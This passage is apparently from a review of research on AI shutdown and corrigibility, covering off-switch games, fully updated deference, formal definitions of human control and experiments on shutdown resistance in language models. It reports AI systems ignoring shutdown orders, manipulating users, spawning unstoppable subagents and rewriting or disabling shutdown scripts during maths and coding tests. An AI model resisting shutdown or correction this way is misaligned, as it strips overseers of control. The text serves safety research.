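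Carey next lets the human order a shutdown, which is worth 0, after the AI has set out on the risky course but before it does any damage. The faulty AI ignores the order. It assumes that people recommend the best action more than 99% of the time and otherwise pick at random. It calculates that carrying on beats shutting down for either value of θ, so it can explain the order only as a random pick. A random pick is equally likely whether θ is 0 or 1, so the order doesn't change the AI's estimate of θ.

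The button works if the programmers hard-code the AI to shut down on command. The human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one anyway. A working AI follows the recommendation and a faulty one ends up shut down, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. (A human who recommends the risky action whenever θ is 0 can raise it to 1.45.)

The loss returns if the AI can reach the risky outcome by a route on which nobody can order a shutdown. The faulty AI expects a sensible human to let it carry on, but it still takes this route because doing so removes the small chance of a mistaken shutdown order. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help the human, because a working AI then shuts down too and the average is 0.

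The negative averages depend on Carey's choice of numbers. With the same odds and a loss below 29, the first game would have been worth playing. But the faulty AI ignores the order in exactly the plays where the human needs it to obey, whatever the numbers are.

### Why the proofs of deference don't help

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem for rational humans holds for any belief the robot might have, even a false one, but it calculates the robot's incentive to defer from that same belief. The faulty AI is certain that continuing is better than shutting down, so its incentive to defer is zero with a perfectly rational human and negative with one who sometimes makes mistakes.

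In a related result, Milli and colleagues show that the best robot can't expect to do worse than an obedient one, assuming that the best robot has the correct probabilities for θ, given the orders so far. Carey points out that an AI with the wrong reward function draws the wrong conclusions from those orders and doesn't get closer to the truth as it receives more. When it disobeys, it can therefore leave the human much worse off.

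He adds that an error in the prior would cause the same trouble, and that a wrong discount rate could cause something similar. To be safe from all such errors, an AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. No computer can reason over all possible worlds and all possible values, so programmers would use approximations. These would have to be free of bugs and leave the AI able to learn whatever turned out to matter later.

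Milli and colleagues test for missing features by having the robot obey at first and check its model against the human's orders. This catches some errors, but Carey describes one it misses. Suppose the robot's software treats two different actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. The human always recommends the good one. The robot predicts every recommendation correctly, passes the test, and from then on always performs the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down.

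Any shutdown button depends on some part of the system working, but Carey objects that deference through uncertainty depends on too many parts, including the prior, the reward function and the way the AI classifies actions. He would rather rely on one small module that checks for shutdown commands and overrides everything else. Its code should be simple enough for programmers to verify, ideally by formal proof. The AI should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore this module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if much of the rest of the system is wrong.

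Programmers could plausibly verify such a module. The incentives are harder to verify, because they come from the large unverified part of the system. In the game with a detour, the override works perfectly, but the faulty AI bypasses it. Carey's conditions therefore raise the original shutdown problem again. He thinks a value-learning system could meet them but doesn't construct one.

### An agent that asks only which drug

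An AI can also learn the wrong thing without any bug. Soares and colleagues gave an example in 2015, before the off-switch game existed. Programmers tell an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The programmers assume that if the agent does something alarming, they can tell it that they are dissatisfied.

This agent is uncertain about its utility function, so it has a reason to study people. It will try to learn whether opiates or stimulants give them more satisfaction, but it will still resist anyone who tries to switch it off to stop it from drugging people.

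This agent treats a protest as evidence. It might conclude that the person protesting is dissatisfied at the moment, and that a different drug would help. It can't conclude that satisfaction was the wrong thing to maximise, because the programmers never made it uncertain about that goal. Soares and his co-authors write that such an agent can undergo changes in its apparent preferences but resists corrections to the formulation from which it works them out.

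### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky, one of those co-authors, developed the point into a general argument in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. The AI in this argument starts with several candidate utility functions, a probability for each, and an account of how people's behaviour bears on them. Arbital's name for the whole is a meta-utility function, but "learning rule" will do here. The argument runs as follows:

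1. The AI's target is whatever its learning rule defines as the correct utility function, and the designers wrote that rule.
2. The AI defers to people because it believes that they can serve the target better than it can with what it knows now.
3. For that to be true, people's behaviour must depend on what the target is, so the AI can learn about the target by observing them.
4. By the AI's own estimate, it therefore does better to avoid shutdown, learn all it can, and then pursue the target itself.
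5. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it acts on the weighted average of the remaining candidates, just like an agent with one fixed utility function.
6. For any learning rule that people know how to write down, this final function is probably far from what they really want.
7. A sufficiently capable AI can foresee all this, so it has a reason to resist shutdown, and any change to its learning rule, from the beginning.

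Suppose the AI begins with three equally likely candidates and starts to pursue the first. It sees its programmers walk towards the button and concludes that the first candidate is wrong, which leaves two with equal odds. Fully pursuing the correct one is worth 100, and fully pursuing the wrong one is worth 0. A compromise between them is worth 40 whichever is correct. If the AI shuts down, people will achieve 60 by themselves in either case.

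| What the AI does | Expected value with 2 candidates left | With 100 left |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one and pursue it | 50 | 1 |
| Shut down | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on, learn which is correct, then pursue it | 95 | 95 |

The last row assumes that learning reduces the result by 5. Without the option to learn, the AI shuts down, even though people are much less capable than it is. A wider range of candidates makes shutdown look even better than guessing, which was the hope behind using uncertainty. But a wider range makes no difference to an AI that can find out which candidate is correct before it acts.

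The people who shut the AI down would probably build an improved version and use it to pursue their goals, which could raise the 60 to more than 95. But this changes the AI's choice only if the improved version would pursue the same target, and people who think the target is wrong will want to replace it.

Arbital explains why it doesn't work to try to break the third premise by making the AI believe that it can never learn which candidate is correct. If people's behaviour depends on the correct candidate, the AI can learn by watching them. If people would behave much the same way whichever candidate was correct, and that behaviour is good enough to be worth deferring to, the AI can probably do something similar but better. If the target has no connection with people's behaviour, the AI has no reason to defer to them.

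The fourth premise resembles Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own warning that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide what to do.

The earlier plan is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise, so deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time has an expected value of 6.8. If the robot can investigate for itself with an error rate of 2%, deciding alone is worth 8 − 12 × 0.02 = 7.76, before subtracting the utility lost by investigating. If that loss is less than 0.96, the robot gains by disabling the switch before investigating, because a human with a working switch could mistakenly block a good plan or allow a bad one.

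If the investigation is sound, this robot helps the human. Yudkowsky's AI may investigate just as carefully, but its designers have set it the wrong question to investigate.

### Whether the uncertainty runs out

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post on the dispute, includes replies by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch game paper, and Yudkowsky's answers to them. Russell describes an AI that begins with a weak prior and converges only gradually. As long as it can still learn, it will choose cautious actions, ask permission and keep observing.

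He also treats "stay on and keep observing" as another plan the AI can propose. If observing might use up scarce resources or block a railway line, the AI can't be sure people will allow it, so it asks them. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem.

Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops learning when more evidence isn't worth the effort of getting it, which can happen well before it is certain of anything. It can also predict that this will happen and protect itself beforehand.

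So Russell's reply works only if the AI's remaining uncertainty is about something an order to stop could settle, such as whether people have a good reason to stop it. The agent with the drugs may never be sure whether opiates or stimulants are better, but that doubt gives it no reason to obey someone who wants it to stop using either. It also has no reason to ask permission to stay on, because it is already sure that staying on is good by its own standard.

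### How broad the prior must be

The blog post illustrates Yudkowsky's argument with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. Once it has asked people what the colour is, it has no further use for them. Russell objects that this AI could exist only if its designers gave every other human goal a probability of zero, which no sensible designer would do.

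Simulations by Milli and colleagues with extra and missing features showed that a broader model of human values helps. Benavoli and colleagues ask whether designers could use what they know about human preferences to build priors that favour deferring, but leave this for future work. They also note that their game assumes that both sides know the prior, which is unlikely in practice.

Besides a prior that includes the truth, the AI needs a correct model of how people's wishes lead to their actions. Suppose a household assistant does the shopping for a smoker who wants to quit but still asks for cigarettes nine days out of ten. The assistant thinks it equally likely that he wants to smoke and that he wants to quit, and assumes that people ask for what they want 90% of the time.

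Each request multiplies the odds that he wants to smoke by nine, and each day without one divides them by nine. After nine requests in ten days, the odds are 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to one. If he then orders the assistant to stop buying cigarettes for good, the odds fall only to about 4.8 million to one, so the assistant treats the order as a slip. More observation makes its mistake worse, even though it initially gave a probability of one half to the truth, that he does not want to smoke.

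A reader of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* pointed out that human irrationality does little harm if the AI knows exactly how people are irrational. Deference breaks down in the long run when the AI's model of human behaviour is wrong, or when its prior leaves out people's real values. A co-author of the post replied that removing all such errors seems impossible, and preferred to build systems that tolerate them, for instance by using several models of human behaviour. The assistant could then at least consider that the smoker's requests come from addiction.

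Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human acts, at least approximately, according to some utility function. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that no such function exists if, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, some human values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. An AI could then be very uncertain about which utility function a person has and still not consider that the person has none. The paper adds that the preferences an AI infers from behaviour in today's world may no longer apply once the AI has changed that world.

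Russell thinks small errors would be tolerable. Suppose the prior excludes people's true utility function but includes one that differs from it by 0.1%, so that they still get at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had. They would probably be far better off than they would be through their own efforts.

This is plausible as he states it, because he measures the difference by its effect on people. Designers can't measure that effect in advance. They can only compare descriptions, where a small gap can have a large effect. Suppose a thousand things matter to people, and each normally contributes between 0 and 1. Leaving one out then removes at most a thousandth of the possible total. But if the omitted one can fall to −1,000 when a powerful AI neglects it, leaving it out can cancel everything else.

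### Whether an AI that is right needs a switch

If the designers get the learning rule right, the AI's final function matches what people want, and the AI is correct when it judges that staying on is better for them. On this view, fully updated deference is a problem only for an AI with the wrong prior or the wrong model of people, which designers should fix directly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues qualify this in a footnote. A robot that knows exactly what a human wants may still lack a fact the human has, and so choose an action the human knows would be disastrous. It still needs an off switch unless it is also right about the facts, or knows where it might be wrong and asks the human.

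*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's confidence in its goal from its confidence in its competence. An agent that regards its goal as settled still has a reason to keep people able to intervene if it expects them to catch its errors in carrying out the goal. If it also trusts its own competence, it has no such reason. Even a correctly specified goal of promoting human welfare could then lead the agent to make sure that people never use their power to overrule it, and it could do so without harming anyone. Clark's argument establishes the direction of this incentive but not its strength, and he grants that agents with real uncertainty about their goals prefer to defer if the conditions of the off-switch game hold.

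Yudkowsky accepts that an AI with a correct learning rule would be safe to leave in charge. He objects that people still couldn't switch it off or edit the rule, so if they had left out one line of code, they couldn't add it later. A shutdown button is meant for people who don't yet know whether they have made such a mistake. Anyone who replies that a correct AI needs no switch is assuming that these people have already found out some other way.

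Russell also rejects the complaint that learning human values only moves the difficulty from the values to the rule for learning them. He compares the problem to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly simpler than the values themselves.

According to the blog post, the two disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. The smoker's assistant and Carey's faulty AI show that this can happen in principle, and in the assistant's case it happens even with a prior that includes the truth. Neither example shows how likely it is. Assistance games may well make it easier to build an AI with the right values, but they don't protect people from an error in the rule the AI uses to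 learn those values.

### Doubting every conclusion

An order to stop could correct the learning rule itself only by convincing the AI that anything it works out from that rule will be worse than what people would do without the AI. Arbital explains that this is hard to arrange because the AI treats the order as evidence. After taking the order into account, the AI reaches a new conclusion, which it has as much reason to trust as the old one.

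Yudkowsky suggests studying a decision theory puzzle called Death in Damascus. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he will die in one of them. Death, an excellent predictor, has told him that he will choose the wrong one. As soon as he decides on one city, he has evidence that he should have chosen the other. A corrigible AI would similarly need to treat reaching a conclusion as evidence against it, unless the conclusion is to shut down. Yudkowsky offers this as a research direction and doesn't claim to have a design.

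*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* leads to much the same conclusion. An assistance game allows only one level of correction, in which people correct the AI's beliefs about its objective. Ideally they could also correct the rule behind those beliefs, and whatever lies behind the rule, but the mathematics for this doesn't seem to exist yet. Without it, people can correct the rule only from outside the AI's reasoning, with something like Carey's override, and they still need to give the AI a reason to leave the override alone.

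## Both approaches under one definition of human control

Carey's override stops a system when somebody gives the order, so it protects people only if they know when to give it. Carey and Everitt include this condition in their definition of human control, which depends on how a system behaves and what happens to people as a result, whatever formula the system uses. They test utility indifference, its causal version and assistance games against this definition.

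Carey and Everitt's running example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot first chooses how to steer the conversation. The user then asks it to stop or lets it carry on, and the chatbot decides whether to comply or, for example, open a new chat window instead. Suppose the conversation is worth 1 to the half of users who enjoy it and −1 to the half who dislike it, while stopping is worth 0. A chatbot that never manipulates and always obeys is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average. Carey and Everitt call a system beneficial if this average is at least 0, which they treat as neutral.

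### Obedience, vigilance and caution

The definition has three parts:

- **Obedience.** Whenever the human asks for shutdown, the system and all its subagents stop. A chatbot that closes its window but leaves a copy sending messages is not obedient.
- **Vigilance.** The human asks for shutdown whenever stopping would be better than continuing, judged by what they have seen and what the system will really do. A user whom the chatbot has talked out of leaving a harmful conversation is not vigilant.
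- **Caution.** Shutting the system down would do no harm on average. A chatbot that has made itself the only holder of a user's medical records is not cautious.

A system is shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and makes sure that the human is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that every such system is beneficial (Proposition 6). If continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human gives the order and the obedient system stops, so the system continues only when that is at least as good as stopping. It therefore does at least as well on average as a system that always stops, which caution guarantees would average 0 or above.

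Without the caution requirement, a system could satisfy the other two parts of the definition by making itself indispensable, because even a vigilant human has no reason to order a shutdown that would be disastrous.

The definition is more permissive than the ban on manipulation that Soares and his co-authors proposed. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would let it continue because the overall effect is good. But the definition is easier to test, because nobody has to establish what the system intended.

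### Guessing right without listening

A system can also stop at the right times without following instructions. Carey and Everitt call a system shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever stopping would be better, whether or not anyone asks. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they want and then does the opposite of what they ask. It stops for exactly the same users as the obedient chatbot, and if it is cautious, it is beneficial too.

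The difference appears when people change their minds. A system is non-obstructive if people do at least as well with it as they would by shutting it down immediately, even after their wishes and orders change. Suppose the users now care only about whether the chatbot obeys them. The chatbot that inverts every order is worth −1 to them, while shutting it down is worth 0, so the chatbot is obstructive.

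By Theorem 14, a system is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that leaves the human vigilant. For any lapse in obedience or vigilance, however rare, the proof constructs human wishes for which that lapse is arbitrarily bad. So a system that merely guesses well can serve people's present wishes while leaving them unable to enforce different ones.

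Theorem 10 gives conditions under which a system can be shutdown aligned only if it keeps the human vigilant and obeys the orders they actually give. It applies to a cautious system that doesn't shut down every time, whose own decision settles whether it stops, and which can never rule out that shutdown is best. Assistance games are meant to produce this behaviour.

### What each method needs

For utility indifference, Proposition 16 lists four conditions:

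1. Every plan that is best for the normal goal when no order comes also keeps the human vigilant.
2. Every such plan leaves the system able to obey an order.
3. Whatever the system does, the human might or might not order a shutdown.
4. Whatever the system does, shutting it down does no harm on average.

If all four conditions hold and U_S penalises a failure to stop heavily enough, the system is weakly shutdown instructable, meaning that it obeys the orders people actually give. This result depends mostly on the conditions. The construction project violates the condition about being able to obey, because the best plan for the normal goal leaves out the halting code. The earlier system that manipulates its overseer for a small reward violates the condition about vigilance.

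Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, requires only that some plan allows the system to obey. Like the earlier repair with a fixed chance of shutdown, it gives the case where the human orders a shutdown a weight that the system can't influence. If U_S penalises failure to stop heavily enough, the system therefore chooses a plan that allows it to obey, so the system on the construction project includes the halting code. If the chosen plan also keeps the human vigilant and shutdown harmless, the system is fully shutdown instructable (Proposition 17).

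Causal indifference does nothing to promote vigilance, though. In the manipulation example, the system gets its small reward for manipulating whether or not an order follows, so it makes the same choice as under utility indifference and harms the human just as much.

An assistance game leads to shutdown alignment under four conditions (Proposition 18). When the AI decides whether to stop, it must know for certain what the human wants and everything the human has observed. Its decision must determine whether it shuts down, and the human must never order an unnecessary shutdown. Carey and Everitt suggest that Theorem 10 could then turn shutdown alignment into weak instructability. But the two results are hard to combine, because Theorem 10 requires an AI that always thinks shutdown might be best, and an AI that knows the human's wishes and observations has no such doubt.

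They also show how an assistance game can go wrong. A human wants one of three actions, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and reports which. The AI gets a slight benefit from manipulating the human, which shifts the report by one place. An AI that knows this manipulates the human, reverses the shift and achieves slightly more than 2/3 on average. If manipulation really shifts reports by two places, the same plan yields −2/3. An AI that left the human alone and did as it was told would get 2/3 in both cases. (The paper's text describes the second human as immune to manipulation, but the plan it gives for that case fits a shift of two places.)

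Carey and Everitt therefore propose constrained optimisation, in which the system maximises its task reward only over plans that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution. If any such plan exists, the result is shutdown instructable by definition.

| Method | What it needs | What it then guarantees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Every best plan for the normal goal keeps people vigilant and the system able to obey; shutdown is always harmless; an order is always possible but never certain | The system obeys the orders people actually give | Any reason to prepare for an order or keep people informed |
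| Causal indifference | Some plan allows obedience; the chosen plan keeps people vigilant and shutdown harmless | Full shutdown instructability | Any reason to keep people informed |
| Assistance game | Certain knowledge of what people want and have seen; control over shutdown; no unnecessary orders | The system stops whenever stopping is better | Obedience when the AI is wrong about people |
| Constrained optimisation | A measure of obedience, vigilance and caution, and a plan that satisfies all three | Full shutdown instructability | A way to measure vigilance and caution |

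The last gap is serious because vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function, and designers who had that function could build a system to maximise it instead. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, or penalties for large and irreversible side effects. But their proofs require vigilance with certainty, which these methods may not ensure.

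### A shutdown order that no task can outweigh

Constrained optimisation never sacrifices human control for task reward, however large. Two later designs also use strict priority, but they give it to things designers can specify without knowing everything people want.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon extend their signalling version of the off-switch game in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. Each option now specifies whether the robot shuts down or stays on and which task action it takes. The human also instructs the robot to shut down or stay on. The robot must never block a shutdown the human has ordered or cause one the human hasn't ordered. Preferences about shutdown must also be independent of preferences about tasks, so that a shutdown order works like an emergency stop.

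Independence means that the robot's utility is a shutdown term plus a task term. Proposition 6 shows that such a robot can satisfy both rules for every task only if the shutdown term depends on the instruction. The simplest such term gives the robot a bonus for following the instruction.

A finite bonus for obedience can be too small. If a task is worth at most 10, a bonus of 100 is enough to make the robot obey. But if disobeying lets the robot complete eleven tasks worth 10 each, it gains 110 and disobeys. An infinite bonus would always be enough, but every obedient option would then be worth infinity, so the robot would have no reason to choose a useful task over a useless one.

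The solution is a lexicographic ranking, in which the robot first compares options on whether they follow the instruction and uses task value only to break ties. Proposition 7 shows that this ranking gives the same preferences as a sufficiently large bonus, and it continues to work for any number of tasks. Such preferences are non-Archimedean, meaning that no amount of task value can outweigh following the instruction.

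Benavoli and colleagues advise designers to build in the shutdown ranking and let the robot learn only the task preferences. If the training data don't record which instruction people had given, the robot learns whatever most of them preferred, so it learns to block shutdown if most of them wanted it to stay on.

### Choices that people cannot make consistently

In these tasks, the human's preferences are incomplete, and the robot has to learn where the gaps are. Thornley instead puts the gaps in the agent's own preferences about when it shuts down.

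Suppose a customer-service manager must choose between a generous refund policy and a strict one. The generous policy is 2 points better for goodwill and 2 points worse for cash. She gives goodwill a weight of 55% on average, but the weight varies by about 10 percentage points from one decision to the next, so she picks the generous policy about 69% of the time. She never makes a mistake by either standard, yet she looks error-prone to a robot that assumes she has a single utility function. A robot that is certain of the human's utility never defers to an error-prone human.

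Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the human answer that neither policy is better, and having the robot learn two utility functions instead of one. If the human is rational, deferring to her is then never clearly worse than the robot's other options (Proposition 5), as in the original off-switch game. They criticise current methods of training language models on human preferences for forcing people to choose.

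The word "requires" in their title is a little strong. A finite bonus is enough if designers can limit how much task value is ever at stake. The strict ranking also rests on assumptions that matter outside the model:

- The human makes errors about tasks but never about the shutdown instruction. Benavoli and colleagues consider this reasonable because the instruction is so simple.
- The robot can't influence the instruction. It gets full marks for obedience whichever instruction it receives, so task value would decide which one it preferred to hear. A robot that could talk people out of shutting it down would have a reason to do so. The design secures obedience, in Carey and Everitt's terms, but not vigilance.
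- The robot complies with certainty or not at all. If an extra inspection of the switch raised the chance of compliance by one in a billion, the strict ranking would put that inspection ahead of any task. Soares and his co-authors had already objected to such endless checking.

Benavoli and colleagues recognise a similar difficulty with other absolute rules, since a robot that may never risk killing anyone can't drive a car to fetch coffee. They think shutdown is easier because designers can prepare for it, for example by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off.

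Because the robot doesn't learn the shutdown ranking, being wrong about people's task preferences can't make it disobey. This only partly solves the misspecification failure, because the robot may still pursue the wrong task until somebody stops it. The model contains no subagents, so it doesn't address the machines that keep running on the construction project. Designers could count a shutdown as complete only when every subagent has stopped, as Carey and Everitt do, but the proofs don't cover how the robot would ensure that.

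### Five ranked objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, ranks several safety objectives above the task:

1. Deference: 1 point for waiting for approval, −1 for acting or switching off without it.
2. Switch access: a penalty of up to 1 for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: 1 point if everything the agent says is true, −1 if anything is false.
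4. Low impact: a penalty of up to 1 for changing a set of other measures, such as whether the agent's objectives are still intact.
5. The task, with a value between −B and B.

The penalties compare the agent's action with doing nothing, so the agent gains nothing by adding more switches or checking them repeatedly.

The agent multiplies each of the five scores by a weight and adds them up. Because the task value has a limit, B, finite weights can produce a strict ranking. For example, B could be 10 and the weights 100 for deference, 70 for switch access, 60 for truthfulness, 50 for low impact and 1 for the task. An agent that acts without approval then loses 200 points for deference. It could gain at most 120 for truthfulness, 50 for low impact and 20 for the task, a total of 190. If waiting leaves the switch intact, acting can't gain any points for switch access, so the agent waits.

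Theorem 1 proves that with suitable weights, every optimal agent in a one-round off-switch game waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells the truth and avoids the penalised side effects. This holds even if the task reward is wrong. Carey's AI with the sign error would still wait for permission, so this design handles misspecification better than an assistance game does.

The answer covers only errors in the task. If the agent has learned the objectives imperfectly, Theorem 2 limits the chance of a failure to a constant times the error. With the weights above, the constant is 0.32. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, even an agent that plans perfectly needs a learned score within 0.008 points of the true one in every situation, on a scale from −290 to 170. The guarantee doesn't cover a large mistake about what counts as waiting or as a working switch. The 2025 version suggests existing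 signals as stand-ins, such as the probability a language model gives to stopping, and any of these could contain such a mistake.

The proof that people benefit also assumes a vigilant human, whereas Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure that the human is vigilant. Truthfulness helps, but the agent loses nothing by staying silent. An agent with the wrong task reward could also choose the true statements most likely to win approval. Nayebi replies that the low-impact objective blocks misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes, but this does not cover misleading statements whose outcomes are reversible.

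### Longer games and subagents

Theorem 3 extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create other agents. By definition, any action that creates a subagent also copies all five objectives into it. This works if the designers can identify every such action. On the construction project, the agent writes control software, and the rule covers that software only if the designers classify writing it as creating an agent. The low-impact objective might penalise uncontrollable machines, depending on which measures the designers chose.

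The theorem also assumes an agent that barely cares about the future. Let γ be the discount factor, the value now of one point in the next round. Each safety margin must be more than 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum of the weights in which the task's weight is multiplied by B. One of these margins is always smaller than the low-impact weight, while the sum is more than four times that weight. So γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8, which means γ must be below 1/9. With the weights in the example, γ must be below 0.009.

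Each further round also multiplies the theorem's upper bound on the chance of failure by more than nine, so over ten rounds the bound is almost uninformative unless the errors are tiny. The guarantee of benefit to people is weaker still because, under the theorem's definitions, it requires the worst safe round to be worth at least B, which is the most any round can be worth. The theorem also applies only to agents that hardly plan ahead, although planning ahead is why agents resist shutdown.

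### Why no general test for corrigibility exists

An attacker might overwrite the five objectives, so Nayebi asks whether anyone could check an altered agent. Proposition 4 shows that no computer program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof in the 2025 version uses an agent that runs an arbitrary program, does nothing in the meantime, and misbehaves only if the program finishes. A perfect test for misbehaviour would therefore reveal whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

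The result rules out a universal test but not a proof about a particular agent, and designers can restrict themselves to agents simple enough to verify. Nayebi also extends the result to tests that use the output of current AI oversight methods, such as debates between AIs.

Over a limited number of steps, an exact test is possible in principle. Proposition 5 claims that a fast randomised test also exists, which seems too strong as worded. Suppose an agent guesses a solution to a huge logic puzzle at random and misbehaves only if the guess is right. Thousands of trial runs would almost certainly miss the violation, although its probability isn't zero. A fast test that always caught it would also show quickly whether any such puzzle has a solution, which most computer scientists believe no method can do. Trial runs can show that violations are rare over the period tested, but not that they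 never happen.

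## Whether the theory fits trained language models

Utility indifference requires a utility function that designers can edit, and the off-switch game requires a prior they can choose. Developers of language models have neither. They train a network with billions of parameters, first to predict text and then to produce answers and actions that score highly. They write the scoring rule, but training sets the parameters, and nobody can identify which part of the network holds its goals, if it has any.

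A trained language model has no place for the correction term f, and no U_N to calculate it from. Developers could add a similar correction to the training score, but a model doesn't necessarily learn to maximise its score. The small networks in *Corrigibility Transformation*, for example, mostly passed up a large reward for shutting down. Installing a prior is no easier, because although a language model can estimate the probability that a user wants something, nothing ensures that its actions depend on the estimate.

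Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), whose argument Thorstad reconstructs, draw a pessimistic conclusion from this gap. They assume that training settles what an agent does in the situations it was trained on, and that every reward function consistent with this behaviour is equally likely to be the one it learned. Suppose the agent then meets a new situation, where it can either shut down or move to a state it can keep returning to. For any reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of the two states gives another that is just as likely. If the agent is patient enough, this second function favours the other state. The chance that the agent favours shutdown is therefore at most about one half. With nine such states, it is at most about one in ten.

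Thorstad rejects the assumption that these reward functions are equally likely. Trained models apply what they have learned to similar cases, so a model that would not steal a garden snake probably would not steal an albino one, even if its training included no albino snakes. A model could likewise learn to comply with shutdown requests in general.

Any approximation of the two methods has to rely on this kind of generalisation. Developers would train the behaviour the theory derives and check whether it carries over to new situations. An approximately indifferent model would give up nothing to make shutdown more or less likely, even if staying on would raise its score. A model trained to approximate the behaviour derived from the off-switch game would be more willing to stop when the person giving the order was better informed.

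Getting a model to accept shutdown is a more modest aim. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) tries to do this in a small model by changing its internal activity as it runs. The model chooses between KEEP and STOP in invented scenarios, and the method is meant to shift its choices towards STOP without changing its answers to other questions. Success would show that the model accepts shutdown in those scenarios, but it could still have an incentive to prevent the shutdown order from being given.

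### Maths problems with an announced shutdown

Most shutdown tests measure only whether a model lets a shutdown happen. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. As Thorstad describes the experiment, a model ran a command to get each new problem, and partway through it received a warning that the next use of the command would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

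The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's prompt also included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt specified that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task, but fell to 2% when the prompt put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". Newer models have since replaced all three, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest.

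Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) made the instructions clearer still. According to Thorstad, they told three leading models that complying meant continuing to request the next problem, and the models stopped resisting. The models also complied when the prompt said they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If they had a strong drive to survive, they should have resisted in that condition.

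Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, found a similar pattern in a 2026 model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. It gave the model a series of maths problems in a simulated Linux system where the model could edit the shutdown script. According to *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, the model disabled the script in 39% of runs when the prompt only warned of the shutdown, and in 2.56% when the prompt told it to allow the shutdown.

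A second group, Concordia AI, reports a similar figure for DeepSeek's flagship model in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation but did not review or revise it. According to Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of the relevant tests when the testers added no guardrails.

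Thorstad warned against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one harmless task, especially since most of the resistance that survived clear instructions came from one model. The DeepSeek results partly address this concern by showing that the behaviour isn't confined to one laboratory's tests or one generation of models. But Fangcun used much the same task, and its results are consistent with Thorstad's other point, that clear instructions remove most of the resistance.

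### Stop orders in the middle of programming work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, test shutdown during ordinary programming work:

1. They take the record of an agent's work on a task and cut it off at a random point.
2. They insert an order to stop and give the shortened record to the model under test.
3. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or ask for a check of the order's digital signature before deciding.
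4. Postponing, refusing and simply continuing with the task all count as non-compliance.

They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software faults to repair), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions with real developers). They used six wordings of the order and ten positions for each task, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

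In a smaller set of runs, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and the named operator, so the order arrived as plain text. They also tested each model with 32 false orders, which it should ignore, hidden in files and query results that it read during its work. The table shows how often each model failed to comply with real orders, in percent, and how many false orders stopped it.

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | Stopped by false orders |
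|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 of 32 |

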